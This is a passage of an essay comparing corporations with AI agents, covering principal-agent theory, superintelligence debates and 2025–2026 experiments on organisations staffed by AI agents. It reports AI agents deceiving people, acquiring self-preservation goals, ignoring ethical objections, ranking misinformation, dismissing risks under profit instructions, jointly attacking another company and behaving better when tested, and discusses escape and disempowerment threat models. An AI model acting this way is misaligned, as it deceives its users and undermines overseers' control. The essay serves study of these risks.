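Nobody can rerun Tenneco's history with a different president. To test whether a real company is one agent, a researcher would instead have to compare whether its stated goal explains its decisions better than a model of the people who make them, including their pay, careers and ties to particular plants.

He would then need some decisions in which only the company's circumstances changed and others in which only its people changed, as when a manager falls ill. The company must not have caused either change. If it replaces a manager because it has already decided to close his plant, the change of manager doesn't explain the closure.

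The translation between the two levels should also be fixed in advance. Suppose the board starts to pay the chief executive according to sales, and the company expands at a loss. A defender of the single-agent description could say that the company's goal has changed, while a critic could say that the description has failed. Unless they have agreed beforehand which changes to the members count as changes to the goal, the defender can reconcile the description with any result.

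Suppose that the company's goal correctly predicts 80% of its choices between two options, that the model of its members predicts 70%, and that each model assigns its predictions a probability equal to its accuracy. The test would then need about 27 independent decisions, on average, before the evidence favoured the goal by 20 to 1. If the alternative were pure chance, it would need about 16. Few companies close 27 plants under comparable conditions, but a supermarket chain sets thousands of prices, and a power company may bid every hour.

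The Texas electricity market comes closest to providing the data needed, but Hortaçsu and Puller lacked a systematic record of who wrote each bid and how the firm paid them. With such a record, researchers could follow a trader who moved from a firm that bid well to one that bid badly. The trader would be the better unit of prediction if the second firm's bids soon resembled those of the first, and the firm would be if the trader began to bid as the new employer always had. But a firm may hire a good trader because it has decided to take bidding seriously, so the most useful cases would be those in which someone had to take over a colleague's bidding at short notice.

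## The comparison with machine intelligence, 1950 to 2026

Computer scientists devised the causal test mainly to study AI systems, but researchers could also apply it to a board of directors. Ideas have passed between the study of organisations and the study of thinking machines since the first computers were built. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called bureaus, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood".

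### People as components

Wiener meant that if an organisation uses its members only as cogs and levers, it makes little difference that they are human, because none of them can ask whether an order makes sense. The staff who shredded the squirrels at Schiphol were in this position. Wiener did not claim that such an organisation has a mind. He feared that organisations, like computers, would give people what they had asked for and not what they wanted. He illustrated this by retelling a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 on a magic paw. A man from their son's employer then tells them that their son has died in the machinery and that the firm will pay them £200.

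Herbert Simon worked on both organisations and machine intelligence. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he described an organisation as a way of dividing a decision that is too large for one person into parts that people with limited knowledge can handle. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Searching every possible proof would have taken too long, so the program used rules of thumb to choose promising steps and stopped at the first proof it found, much as Simon's house seller takes the first good offer. Before the program ran on a computer, Simon gave his family and some students each a card with one part of the program, and they carried it out together as a small organisation.

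Newell and Simon called their subject "complex information processing". Two later admirers, in a passage that The Living Library reprints, explain that Simon counted AI, administration and economics among the "sciences of the artificial", which study the things people make to model their surroundings and act on them. The historian Jonnie Penn argued in 2018 that AI resembles a corporation partly because its founders took their idea of intelligence from decision-making in organisations. If he is right, the likeness between an office and an early AI program is poor evidence that intelligence in general works like an office. His explanation fits the Logic Theorist better than current AI models, which learn from examples and descend from the simplified models of nerve cells that other researchers built in the 1940s and 1950s.

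### Corporations as the first artificial agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued that people who worry about intelligent robots have overlooked the artificial agents they already live with, which are corporations. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A corporation meets this definition, though so does a thermostat. A corporation also has goals, makes plans and keeps knowledge in its files and its employees' heads.

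Kuipers's better argument is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. This shows that Jobs was not Apple. It doesn't show that Apple had a goal of its own, because Jobs had lost a power struggle with the chief executive, John Sculley, and the board had sided with Sculley. Kuipers accepts that the dismissal was a political process among managers, but replies that a corporation can decide through such a process, just as a brain can decide through competing signals between nerve cells. That is possible, but someone who knew how the directors would vote could have predicted the outcome without treating it as Apple's own decision.

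He also thought corporations lack a conscience and an imagination, and must rely on their members for both. He believed the danger to people was subjugation rather than extinction, and compared their prospects to those of the chicken and the dairy cow.

In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He distinguished a company's overt goal, such as making cars or beer, from the implicit goal that all companies share, revenue. A company that makes no money goes bankrupt or is bought. Most companies earn revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but some arrange for the money to come in regardless. Car makers, for example, lobbied for laws and town plans that favoured cars over buses and trams.

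Stross's argument for the implicit goal is about selection, and it establishes less than he claims. As Alchian pointed out, a firm survives if it makes some profit, so selection alone gives no reason to expect firms to maximise revenue or profit. Stross also says that the car industry looks like a single-minded maximiser only when one includes the oil companies, road builders and insurers. But one can find a maximiser almost anywhere if one may choose the members of the group after seeing the result.

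The same month, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, published an essay on BuzzFeed that *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes at length. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang noticed that this machine does what technology start-ups would like to do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy every competitor. It lacks insight, which he defines as the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is a good idea. The people who run corporations have this ability, but he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. According to Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), he concluded that companies are the machines that most need to "wake up" and recognise the consequences of what they do.

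### Power without intelligence

David Runciman, the political theorist who extended Hobbes's idea of the artificial person to AI, presented the comparison to AI researchers in a 2017 talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*. In *The Handover* (2023), he argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents with superhuman power but no superhuman intelligence, a combination he calls "superagency". Unlike a person, a state can fight a war or run a pension system for centuries, and it can do so under a foolish king as well as a clever one. On this view, its strength comes from a mechanism that works regardless of who operates it.

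The mechanism is also easy to copy. Runciman attributes the prosperity of Denmark and South Korea, which otherwise have little in common, to a modern form of state that people can set up almost anywhere. He argues that such states and companies spread from the seventeenth century onwards and helped to produce explosive growth and double life expectancy. He calls this the First Singularity, after the "singularity" that some futurists expect from AI. His argument is hard to test, because science and steam power spread over much the same period, and many countries with a modern constitution and company law have stayed poor. But his distinction between power and intelligence is useful, because an AI system could have large effects without being cleverer than people if a state or company gave it the authority to act.

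Yuval Noah Harari also emphasises this danger in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. Clay tablets and printing presses connected people, but a person still had to read each document and decide what to do. Computers can make decisions and pass them to other computers, so Harari regards them as members of the network and not just links in it. He adds that American law already treats companies as legal persons. An incorporated AI might be able to own and invest money and spend it on lobbying without a new law on the rights of machines. At present, people would still have to register such a company and answer for it in court, and they could be held responsible for what it did.

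### AI models as markets and bureaucracies

The writers discussed so far compare corporations with AI because they consider both to be agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) instead compares large models with markets and bureaucracies, on the grounds that none of them is an agent. Large models are the programs behind chatbots and image generators, which learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of text and pictures.

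Farrell and colleagues begin with how markets and governments compress information. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a government statistic sums up a population, but nobody can recover the original facts from either. Before 2008, central banks relied on a few such figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was developing. They argue that a large model similarly summarises what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers. The researchers therefore ask about models what people have long asked about markets and bureaucracies, such as who profits and whether everyone will end up sounding alike. A model is most accurate about what was common in its training data, so it could well push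 unusual writing towards the average.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They think people mistake these systems for agents because stories are easier to follow than statistics.

They are probably right that a model's knowledge comes from human writing, but a model can be both a summary of that writing and an agent. Programmers now give models a fault to repair and leave them to work. The model runs the program, reads the error message and tries something else if the repair fails. A programmer who assumes that the model is trying to fix the fault will predict its behavior quite well, while nobody could predict it by hand from the probabilities of words. But the goal comes from the programmer and usually lasts only as long as the task. Such a system passes the test of prediction,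 which a market fails, but does poorly on persistence.

In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong accepts the comparison with older institutions but thinks the pace has changed. He calls markets and bureaucracies "slow-AI" and describes the new systems as fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Whether a corporation is already superintelligent depends on what the word means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks far better.

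According to AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. Bostrom, however, reserved the term for something much more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can divide these jobs among themselves. It can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Ten thousand average physicists in Einstein's place would probably not have discovered general relativity either, according to the website. A reader objected that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might together achieve what a much better mind achieves alone. Nobody can rule this out, and Einstein needed a friend, Marcel Grossmann, to show him the right mathematics. But no company has a known method for producing such discoveries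 by hiring more staff.

The difference between numbers and speed is easy to calculate. Suppose a project has S hours of work that must happen in sequence and P hours that people can share. With N workers, each k times as fast as an ordinary person, it takes

time = (S + P/N) / k

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967. The table assumes 1,000 hours of sequential work and 9,000 hours that people can share.

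| Workers | Speed of each | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,090 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 |

One worker who is ten times as fast as an ordinary worker finishes slightly before a team of ten thousand ordinary workers. The same limit kept Radner's clerks from totaling a thousand reports in fewer than eleven steps. The calculation overstates the large team's speed because it leaves out the time members would spend explaining their work to one another.

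### Go, chess and aircraft

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, compared the two kinds of system in more detail in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. His machine column mostly describes a hypothetical "paperclip maximiser", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which can redesign itself to do so. The last column of the table adds what is now broadly true of commercial AI systems.

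| Property | Large corporation | Yudkowsky's imagined machine | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Very strong | Very strong | Strong, as many copies can share a job |
| Serial speed | That of its people | Far above human | Far above human for reading and writing |
| Internal bandwidth | Speech, meetings and documents | One very large mind | Large within a model, but copies mostly exchange text |
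| Copying | Has to hire and train | Exact copies | Exact copies, if there are enough chips |
| Self-improvement | Slow, and can't redesign its people | Rewrites its own methods | Models help engineers to build later models |
| Coherence of goals | Members pull in different directions | One fixed goal | Varies with training and instructions |
| Reliance on human consent | Staff can refuse or resign | None, once it is powerful enough | Needs people for chips, power and access |
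| Equal rivals | Other companies and states | Possibly none | Several companies have comparable models |

Yudkowsky's examples for the first two rows are games and aircraft. A company the size of Microsoft would have lost a game of Go to the world champion in 2010, because the rest of the staff could hardly have improved the play of its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. He won, but it took four months and 62 moves. The World was much stronger than most of its members, partly because a few talented young players advised it. Its members also argued about their plans on public message boards, where Kasparov could read them. But Boeing can build a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could design, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the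 brakes.

A company did beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol. Employees can divide up the work of building a Go program, even though they can't easily divide up the work of choosing a move. Corporations can therefore get around some of their limits by making AI. A comparison that treats corporations and AI as separate kinds of system leaves this out.

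Bandwidth matters because people have to put what they know into words before anyone else can use it. This causes the control loss Williamson described and the reading time in Bolton and Dewatripont's model. Current AI agents working in a group have some of the same limitation, since they mostly send one another written messages, but they read them in seconds.

The clearest advantage of current AI systems is that they can be copied. A firm with one excellent engineer may search for years for a second, while an AI company can run thousands of copies of its best model the next day. Copies are less useful for checking work than for doing it, because three copies of one model may all approve the same bad project. Sah and Stiglitz's committee of three improved on a single screener only because its members made different mistakes.

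Yudkowsky thinks corporations show little interest in improving how they think. Few use internal prediction markets, where employees bet on, for example, whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Someone in a company can often see a better plan than the one it follows, as the forecasters did at the airline whose fares were too low. But he understates what organisations have achieved. Written accounts, vertical files and the telegraph each took decades to spread, but they all improved how organisations processed information without changing the people in them.

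On coherence of goals, Yudkowsky points out that even tobacco companies employ people who would refuse to be turned into paperclips. A director may also turn down a profitable crime because he would go to prison for it while the shareholders kept most of the gain. The imagined machine has no such divisions, but this is an assumption, not a finding about AI. The evidence on real systems is mixed. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent experiments in which AI agents seemed to acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and deceived people or other agents. Such behavior need not be single-minded, since a system can deceive its users about one task and serve them faithfully in the next.

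### Do corporations show that superintelligence is manageable?

People have lived for centuries with organisations that can do things no individual can, and have mostly benefited. Some conclude that they could live with superintelligent machines too. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes a new case must be as harmless as a familiar one, when machines may lack the properties that make corporations safe. A company moves at human speed, so regulators have time to react. It depends on employees, who may refuse an order or report it to the police, and it faces rivals of about its own size, including states with armies.

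A defender of the inference can drop the claim that corporations are superintelligent and rely only on competition between rivals. If many AI systems of similar ability serve different owners, each may keep the others in check, as companies and governments do now. Several companies now have comparable models. This is the best argument for optimism from the comparison, but it needs two assumptions. One is that no system gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky imagines two AI projects that start two months apart, in which the leader learns to improve itself and gains an unbeatable advantage. The other assumption is that the systems don't cooperate against their owners. Runciman raises this possibility when he suggests that states, corporations and AIs may have more in common with one another than with people.

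The history of companies is also less reassuring than the inference requires. The East India Company's men overthrew the ruler of Bengal before London could reply to a letter, though they were no more intelligent than the directors and had no faster ships. Parliament eventually brought the Company under control, but this took decades, and the people of Bengal had no power to do the same. An AI that acts in seconds on matters its owners review once a week would put the owners in roughly the directors' position.

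### Are corporations the real danger?

Chiang wrote that fears of superintelligent AI are probably sincere but don't reflect a real threat. He argued that technology billionaires imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because they do business that way, and that people should worry more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and future AIs resemble each other, because both pursue a goal while ignoring much of what people care about. Facebook's employees know that users value friendships outside the internet, but the company's incentives don't make it act on that knowledge. But Alexander rejected Chiang's conclusion. Stars and fusion power plants also resemble each other, and nobody infers from this that fusion power plants will never exist. If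 anything, a real similarity of mechanism is a reason to take the danger from AI more seriously. He also pointed out that Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and Yudkowsky had developed the theory of that danger before Silicon Valley billionaires took it up.

This seems decisive against the claim that the likeness shows AI to be harmless. Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and used AI to describe it. If so, his complaint about companies could be correct whatever happens with AI. One reader added that the two dangers are connected, because the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that put profit first. A company that would release a dangerous product to beat a competitor might release a dangerous AI for the same reason. Companies would then be a large part of the danger from AI. This claim is stronger than Chiang's,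 and it doesn't require choosing between the two dangers. It becomes more plausible as companies replace staff with AI systems, because they lose some of the people who might have objected.

### Do the tools for governing firms carry over?

Owners have spent centuries trying to get managers to serve them, and an AI's developers have a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training, with an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation. If a warehouse pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, his contract won't cover a vase in his way. He walks around it because he knows his employer, the courts and his colleagues would all expect him to, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over.

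Contracts therefore work because people fill the gaps from an external structure of laws and customs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI that can do the same. A contract alone would not be enough for an AI, because it depends on knowledge that the human worker supplies. Their paper predates current language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about such situations and would usually answer that the robot should go around the vase. For these models, the remaining difficulty is whether this knowledge guides their actions. At Facebook, similarly, the staff's knowledge of what users valued did not determine what the company did.

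Economists have also studied what happens when a contract rewards only part of a job. Suppose an employee divides ten hours between answering calls, which his firm can count, and fixing the causes of complaints, which it can't. If the value of his work is the product of the hours he spends on each, an even split is worth 25. A bonus for each call might lead him to spend nine hours on calls and one on fixing causes, which is worth only 9. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a firm may therefore do better to pay a flat salary. AI developers do something comparable when they limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour. This is a weaker remedy than a salary because an employee without a bonus may still care about the job, and developers are still trying to find out whether a model does.

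The economist Robin Hanson drew a more optimistic conclusion from this research. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which automated companies and police forces gradually learn to seek influence, until people lose control of them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this fear does not fit the large economic literature on how agents fail their principals. Economists usually measure such failures by the agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond what he could earn elsewhere. In a simple model, a storekeeper can steal goods worth g, and the owner catches him with probability p. A thief who is caught keeps the goods but has to take another job at the ordinary wage. He stays honest if

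agency rent ≥ g / p

If a storekeeper could steal $3,000 and the owner catches half of all thieves, she must pay him $6,000 more than he could earn elsewhere to deter him. If she catches one in ten, she must pay him $30,000 more. This cost grows as the storekeeper becomes harder to watch, but she can still compare it with the benefit of having one.

In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument. They found real similarities between the two problems but concluded that the results don't transfer easily. Economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than his principal, and small changes in their assumptions can change their results substantially. Agency rents also measure only part of what people fear from AI. In the storekeeper example, the formula assumes that the owner can dismiss the storekeeper,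 that the storekeeper has another job to go to and that he can't take the whole business. An AI has no ordinary wage, and if it could seize the business and prevent its own dismissal, no rent would keep it honest. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* similarly replies that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop an AI that abuses its position. Human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it.

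That is a good reason to distrust the old results, but a weaker reason to give up the method. Carlier and Davidson themselves thought extended models might still be useful, because agency rents could let AI agents accumulate wealth and influence, and such models are the best way to estimate these rents. They made a possible exception for the most extreme scenarios. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* goes further, claiming that economists have already defined several behaviours that AI researchers have recently named, such as an agent hiding its aims until it has a better opportunity. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, proposes using the rules that Elinor Ostrom found in communities that share fisheries or irrigation water. One rule is to punish a first offence lightly and later ones more severely.

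Such rules assume that the offender is one identifiable party who expects to take part again. A fisherman who loses his licence for a week feels the loss. If one of a thousand copies of a model breaks a rule, it isn't clear whom a fine or a week's suspension would punish, or whether it would change anything.

Developers, however, have tools that no employer has. They can read everything an AI agent writes, test a model on a thousand slight variations of one situation, and withdraw it everywhere at once. These tools work less well if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, as factory managers do when they know when an inspector is coming.

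## Organisations staffed by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Developers can also decide who works with whom. They now build AI organisations, in which several AI agents have different roles, send one another messages and work towards a common goal. Researchers can run experiments on these groups that nobody can run on a real firm. Tenneco announced the closure of its Gijón plant only once, and its managers' discussions of it at headquarters stayed confidential. With an AI organisation, a researcher can assign the same task fifty times, replace every member while keeping the job descriptions, change who reports to whom and read all the messages.

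### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of AI agents with a single agent that used the same model. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had trained to follow a published set of principles. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The study used two organisations staffed by AI agents, a consultancy and a software team. The consultancy had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and a communication director who wrote the final proposal. It answered ten requests from invented clients, each modelled on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. The software team had a project manager who divided up the work and coders who needed a colleague's approval for their code. Its first task was to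 recommend news articles, where false stories attracted more readers. Its second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. Neither software task had a solution that fully met both the business goal and the ethical one.

The single agent received the same requests. For the consultancy tasks, it also received a list of roles and an instruction to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing its proposal. The comparison was therefore mainly between one agent imagining a team and a team of separate agents.

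In one request, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. It mentioned that the borrowers who earned it the most, by refinancing repeatedly and paying late fees, were often poor or from minorities. In one run, the single agent refused to target these people and proposed products that would help customers build credit. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. In one of the organisation's runs, its consultants proposed finding districts where households earned less than $45,000, selling people there loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Their proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

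On average across the tasks, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. Some of this gap came from refusals, which scored close to 7. Without them, the gap was 2.27 points, or 1.59 times the typical spread of scores between proposals (Cohen's d).

AI models did the grading, and they might have rewarded cautious wording. Shen and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the single agents 0.72 and the organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. The crowdworkers also rated the single agents higher, but the effect was half as large by Cohen's d (0.87 against 1.74). Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so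 the level of agreement between raters is unknown.

### How objections got lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two likely causes. One was the division of labour. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but an agent whose job was to search the web or project the finances did so without asking what the plan was for. An agent working alone received the whole request and always considered the ethics.

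The other cause was that objections had little effect. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then left those colleagues out of later emails. Others tried to be helpful to everyone and added a caveat to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it.

In one run of the news task, two parts of the same project contradicted each other. One coder wrote in the documentation that the system would limit misinformation, while another, working separately, wrote a ranking program that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Neither saw the other's work. The request allowed only two false stories, but the team's 50 recommendations included 44, compared with 10 for a single agent. This looks more like a mistake than a decision. But the false stories also brought in more readers, so anyone who inferred the team's purpose from its results would conclude that it had chosen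 readers over accuracy.

The experiments only partly support these explanations. Imagining the roles did not make the single agent less ethical, so separating the agents must have mattered. But the design can't show how much of the ethical decline came from narrow tasks and how much from ignored emails.

### New staff in the same offices

Shen and colleagues tested 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, around a central hub, in flat groups or at random. The arrangement made little difference, although hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more. Proposals scored lower on ethics when more agents had instructions to ignore it.

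Peer approval did not prevent the problem in the software team. One agent had written a more balanced program but still approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation, and reviewers often just ran the existing tests. Every team had to use peer approval, however, so the study can't show whether the problem would have been worse without it.

Switching to a newer model had a much larger effect. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

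| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

This comes close to the test of persistence, because the offices stayed the same while all the staff changed. In the consultancy and on the sepsis task, the organisation's bias towards business almost disappeared when the staff were replaced. On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Weber expected an office to work much as before under a new holder, but in two of these three cases the holder mattered more than the office.

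The three other models gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. GPT-5-Mini got better business results alone, because in a group it often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI had not trained its models on Anthropic's principles, but Shen and colleagues still found a gap in only some scenarios when they graded the models by OpenAI's own published rules. All five models date from 2025. The title of the team's shorter summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, adds the words "can be", which suits these mixed results.

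The results also don't show that these organisations had a goal of their own. The client's request gave every member the same business goal, and the group lost a limit on how to pursue it. To apply the causal definition of a collective agent, researchers would have to change the circumstances and see whether the group responds as one decision-maker would. For example, they could tell the consultants that regulators will fine the bank more than the new loans would earn. A single profit-seeker would drop the plan, but a group whose members never look beyond their own tasks might continue with it.

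AI agents can also form a group that nobody set up. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI agents had acted together for several days in an unauthorised attack on another company. Its co-investigator Greenblatt (2026) reports the finding in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Lewis Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents might develop goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual" (quoted in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). Joint action alone is weak evidence of such a goal, because agents with similar assignments may each have their own reason to help the others.

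### One sentence about profit

The AI consultancy's clients openly asked for profit. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), Eric So of MIT tested whether a general instruction to maximise profit changes how an AI model judges risks. He studied single models, but had them read reports and decide what the board needs to see, a job that any large organisation has to fill.

Eight models from eight developers acted as the financial assistant of a fictional manufacturer. Each read a document containing an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from an internal expert. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were below the official reporting threshold.

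The models received no business goal in the first version. In the second, they read that their primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that their employer would judge them on whether they avoided both escalating routine matters and missing serious ones. The third version also described the consequences of both errors. Each of the eight models was tested 50 times on every combination of three documents and three versions, for a total of 3,600 trials.

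The basic profit instruction increased the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. It also reduced recommendations to inform the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The third version had similar but somewhat smaller effects. Almost every model's written reasoning acknowledged the risk, with or without the instruction. But under the basic instruction, 36.1% of the models' reasoning used profit as a reason to dismiss the risk, compared with 24.2% without it.

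Such small shifts can add up in a hierarchy. Suppose a warning must get through three reviewers, each of whom independently forwards it at the measured rate. The board then receives 41% of the warnings without the profit instruction (0.744³) and 22% with it (0.605³). This is control loss even though every reviewer is trying to follow the instructions. The loss would probably be smaller if all three reviewers were copies of one model, since they would often make the same judgement.

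The result warrants caution. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 hardly changed. The documents were also borderline cases in which, as So acknowledges, a competent reviewer could reasonably decide either way. Accepting the reassurance was therefore not always a mistake. Every model raised the alarm when the danger was obvious.

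The models may also have been responding to the idea of thinking like an executive as much as to profit itself. A follow-up with four models dropped the warning about needless escalation and varied the goal. The profit goal still increased acceptance by 8.3 points, but an instruction to use sound business judgement increased it by nearly as much, 7.2 points. A safety goal had almost no effect.

### A checker with one job

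Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, is more hopeful about what organisational structure can do. Human institutions use auditors, referees and separate duties so that they don't have to rely on everyone being honest and careful. Waites built a document-writing system on the same principle.

One agent drafts the text. A second, the Corroborator, checks whether the sources support the draft. A third, the Critic, judges whether the argument is clear and complete. The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but cannot access the sources, whereas a human referee who promises not to look up an author's name can still do so.

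In 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it checked as fabricated. The system completed 69% of its tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% between the first draft and the accepted one. In one case, Waites set a task that the system could not do without inventing material. It invented some at first, but over five rounds it moved to refusing and suggesting alternatives, although nothing in its instructions told it to.

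These figures come from a working system without a control group, and all the agents came from one family of models. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. The 79% improvement is partly a result of the procedure, because only documents that satisfied the checkers received a final score. We also can't conclude much from a high rate of detected fabrication without knowing how often the Corroborator was right.

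Shen and colleagues found that agents who saw only part of a task neglected ethics, whereas Waites deliberately restricts what agents see. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Corroborator's narrow job is to enforce a limit, and a draft can't proceed without its approval. Nobody in the consultancy had ethics as a job or could stop a proposal. The obvious experiment is to add an agent to the consultancy whose only duty is to check for harm and who can veto the result. Shen and colleagues suggest monitors of this kind for future work.

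### When institutions no longer need people

Staff can refuse orders, which gives human organisations a check on their leaders that nobody had to design. Frederick the Great could not abolish serfdom without his officials, and they ignored him. A leader's dependence on staff can also protect the public from a bad order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people would lose much of their influence over firms and states if AI took over the work of their staff.

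"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is explicit and includes voting, strikes and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, because firms and states can't function without human labour and thought. Firms therefore have to pay people, who can then buy what they want from other firms. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it.

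Suppose a state taxes all income at 30%, and total income is 100. If workers earn 60, their taxes bring in 18 of the state's 30. If AI systems do most of the work and workers earn only 10 of the 100, their taxes bring in 3. A general strike would then threaten 10% of the state's revenue instead of 60%, so the government would have less reason to give workers what they want.

This could happen without any AI system rebelling. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not, so selection would favour firms with fewer people in charge. As those firms grow, they could spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion in their favour, which would make it harder for voters to stop the process. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but decide less and less. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs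 in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Those in power have sometimes mistreated people they needed, as officials in Ur did their labourers and Prussian landowners did their serfs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that past institutions did terrible things, but argue that those which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Oil states are a rough guide to what might happen if states needed people less, because they can fund themselves without taxing much labour. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say but generous benefits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one, which suggests that an established democracy can survive losing tax revenue from workers. But oil states still need human police, soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen to a state that didn't.

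The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory leaves out conflict. He considers it technologically deterministic because it treats technology as the main cause of social change and people as bystanders. All its feedback loops make the problem worse, and none represents the resistance the problem would provoke. He points out that people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their place may organise against it long before it can. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from AI itself.

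Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, but they answer mainly by describing how economic power could weaken political resistance. Their theory also suggests that the timing of resistance matters. A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, so people who wait until AI has replaced them will have lost one of their main ways to resist. If Jedlička is right that people react to the expectation of AI, they may act early enough. But workers who think replacement is inevitable may instead give up training for the jobs that would have kept them influential.

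### Corporations run by AI

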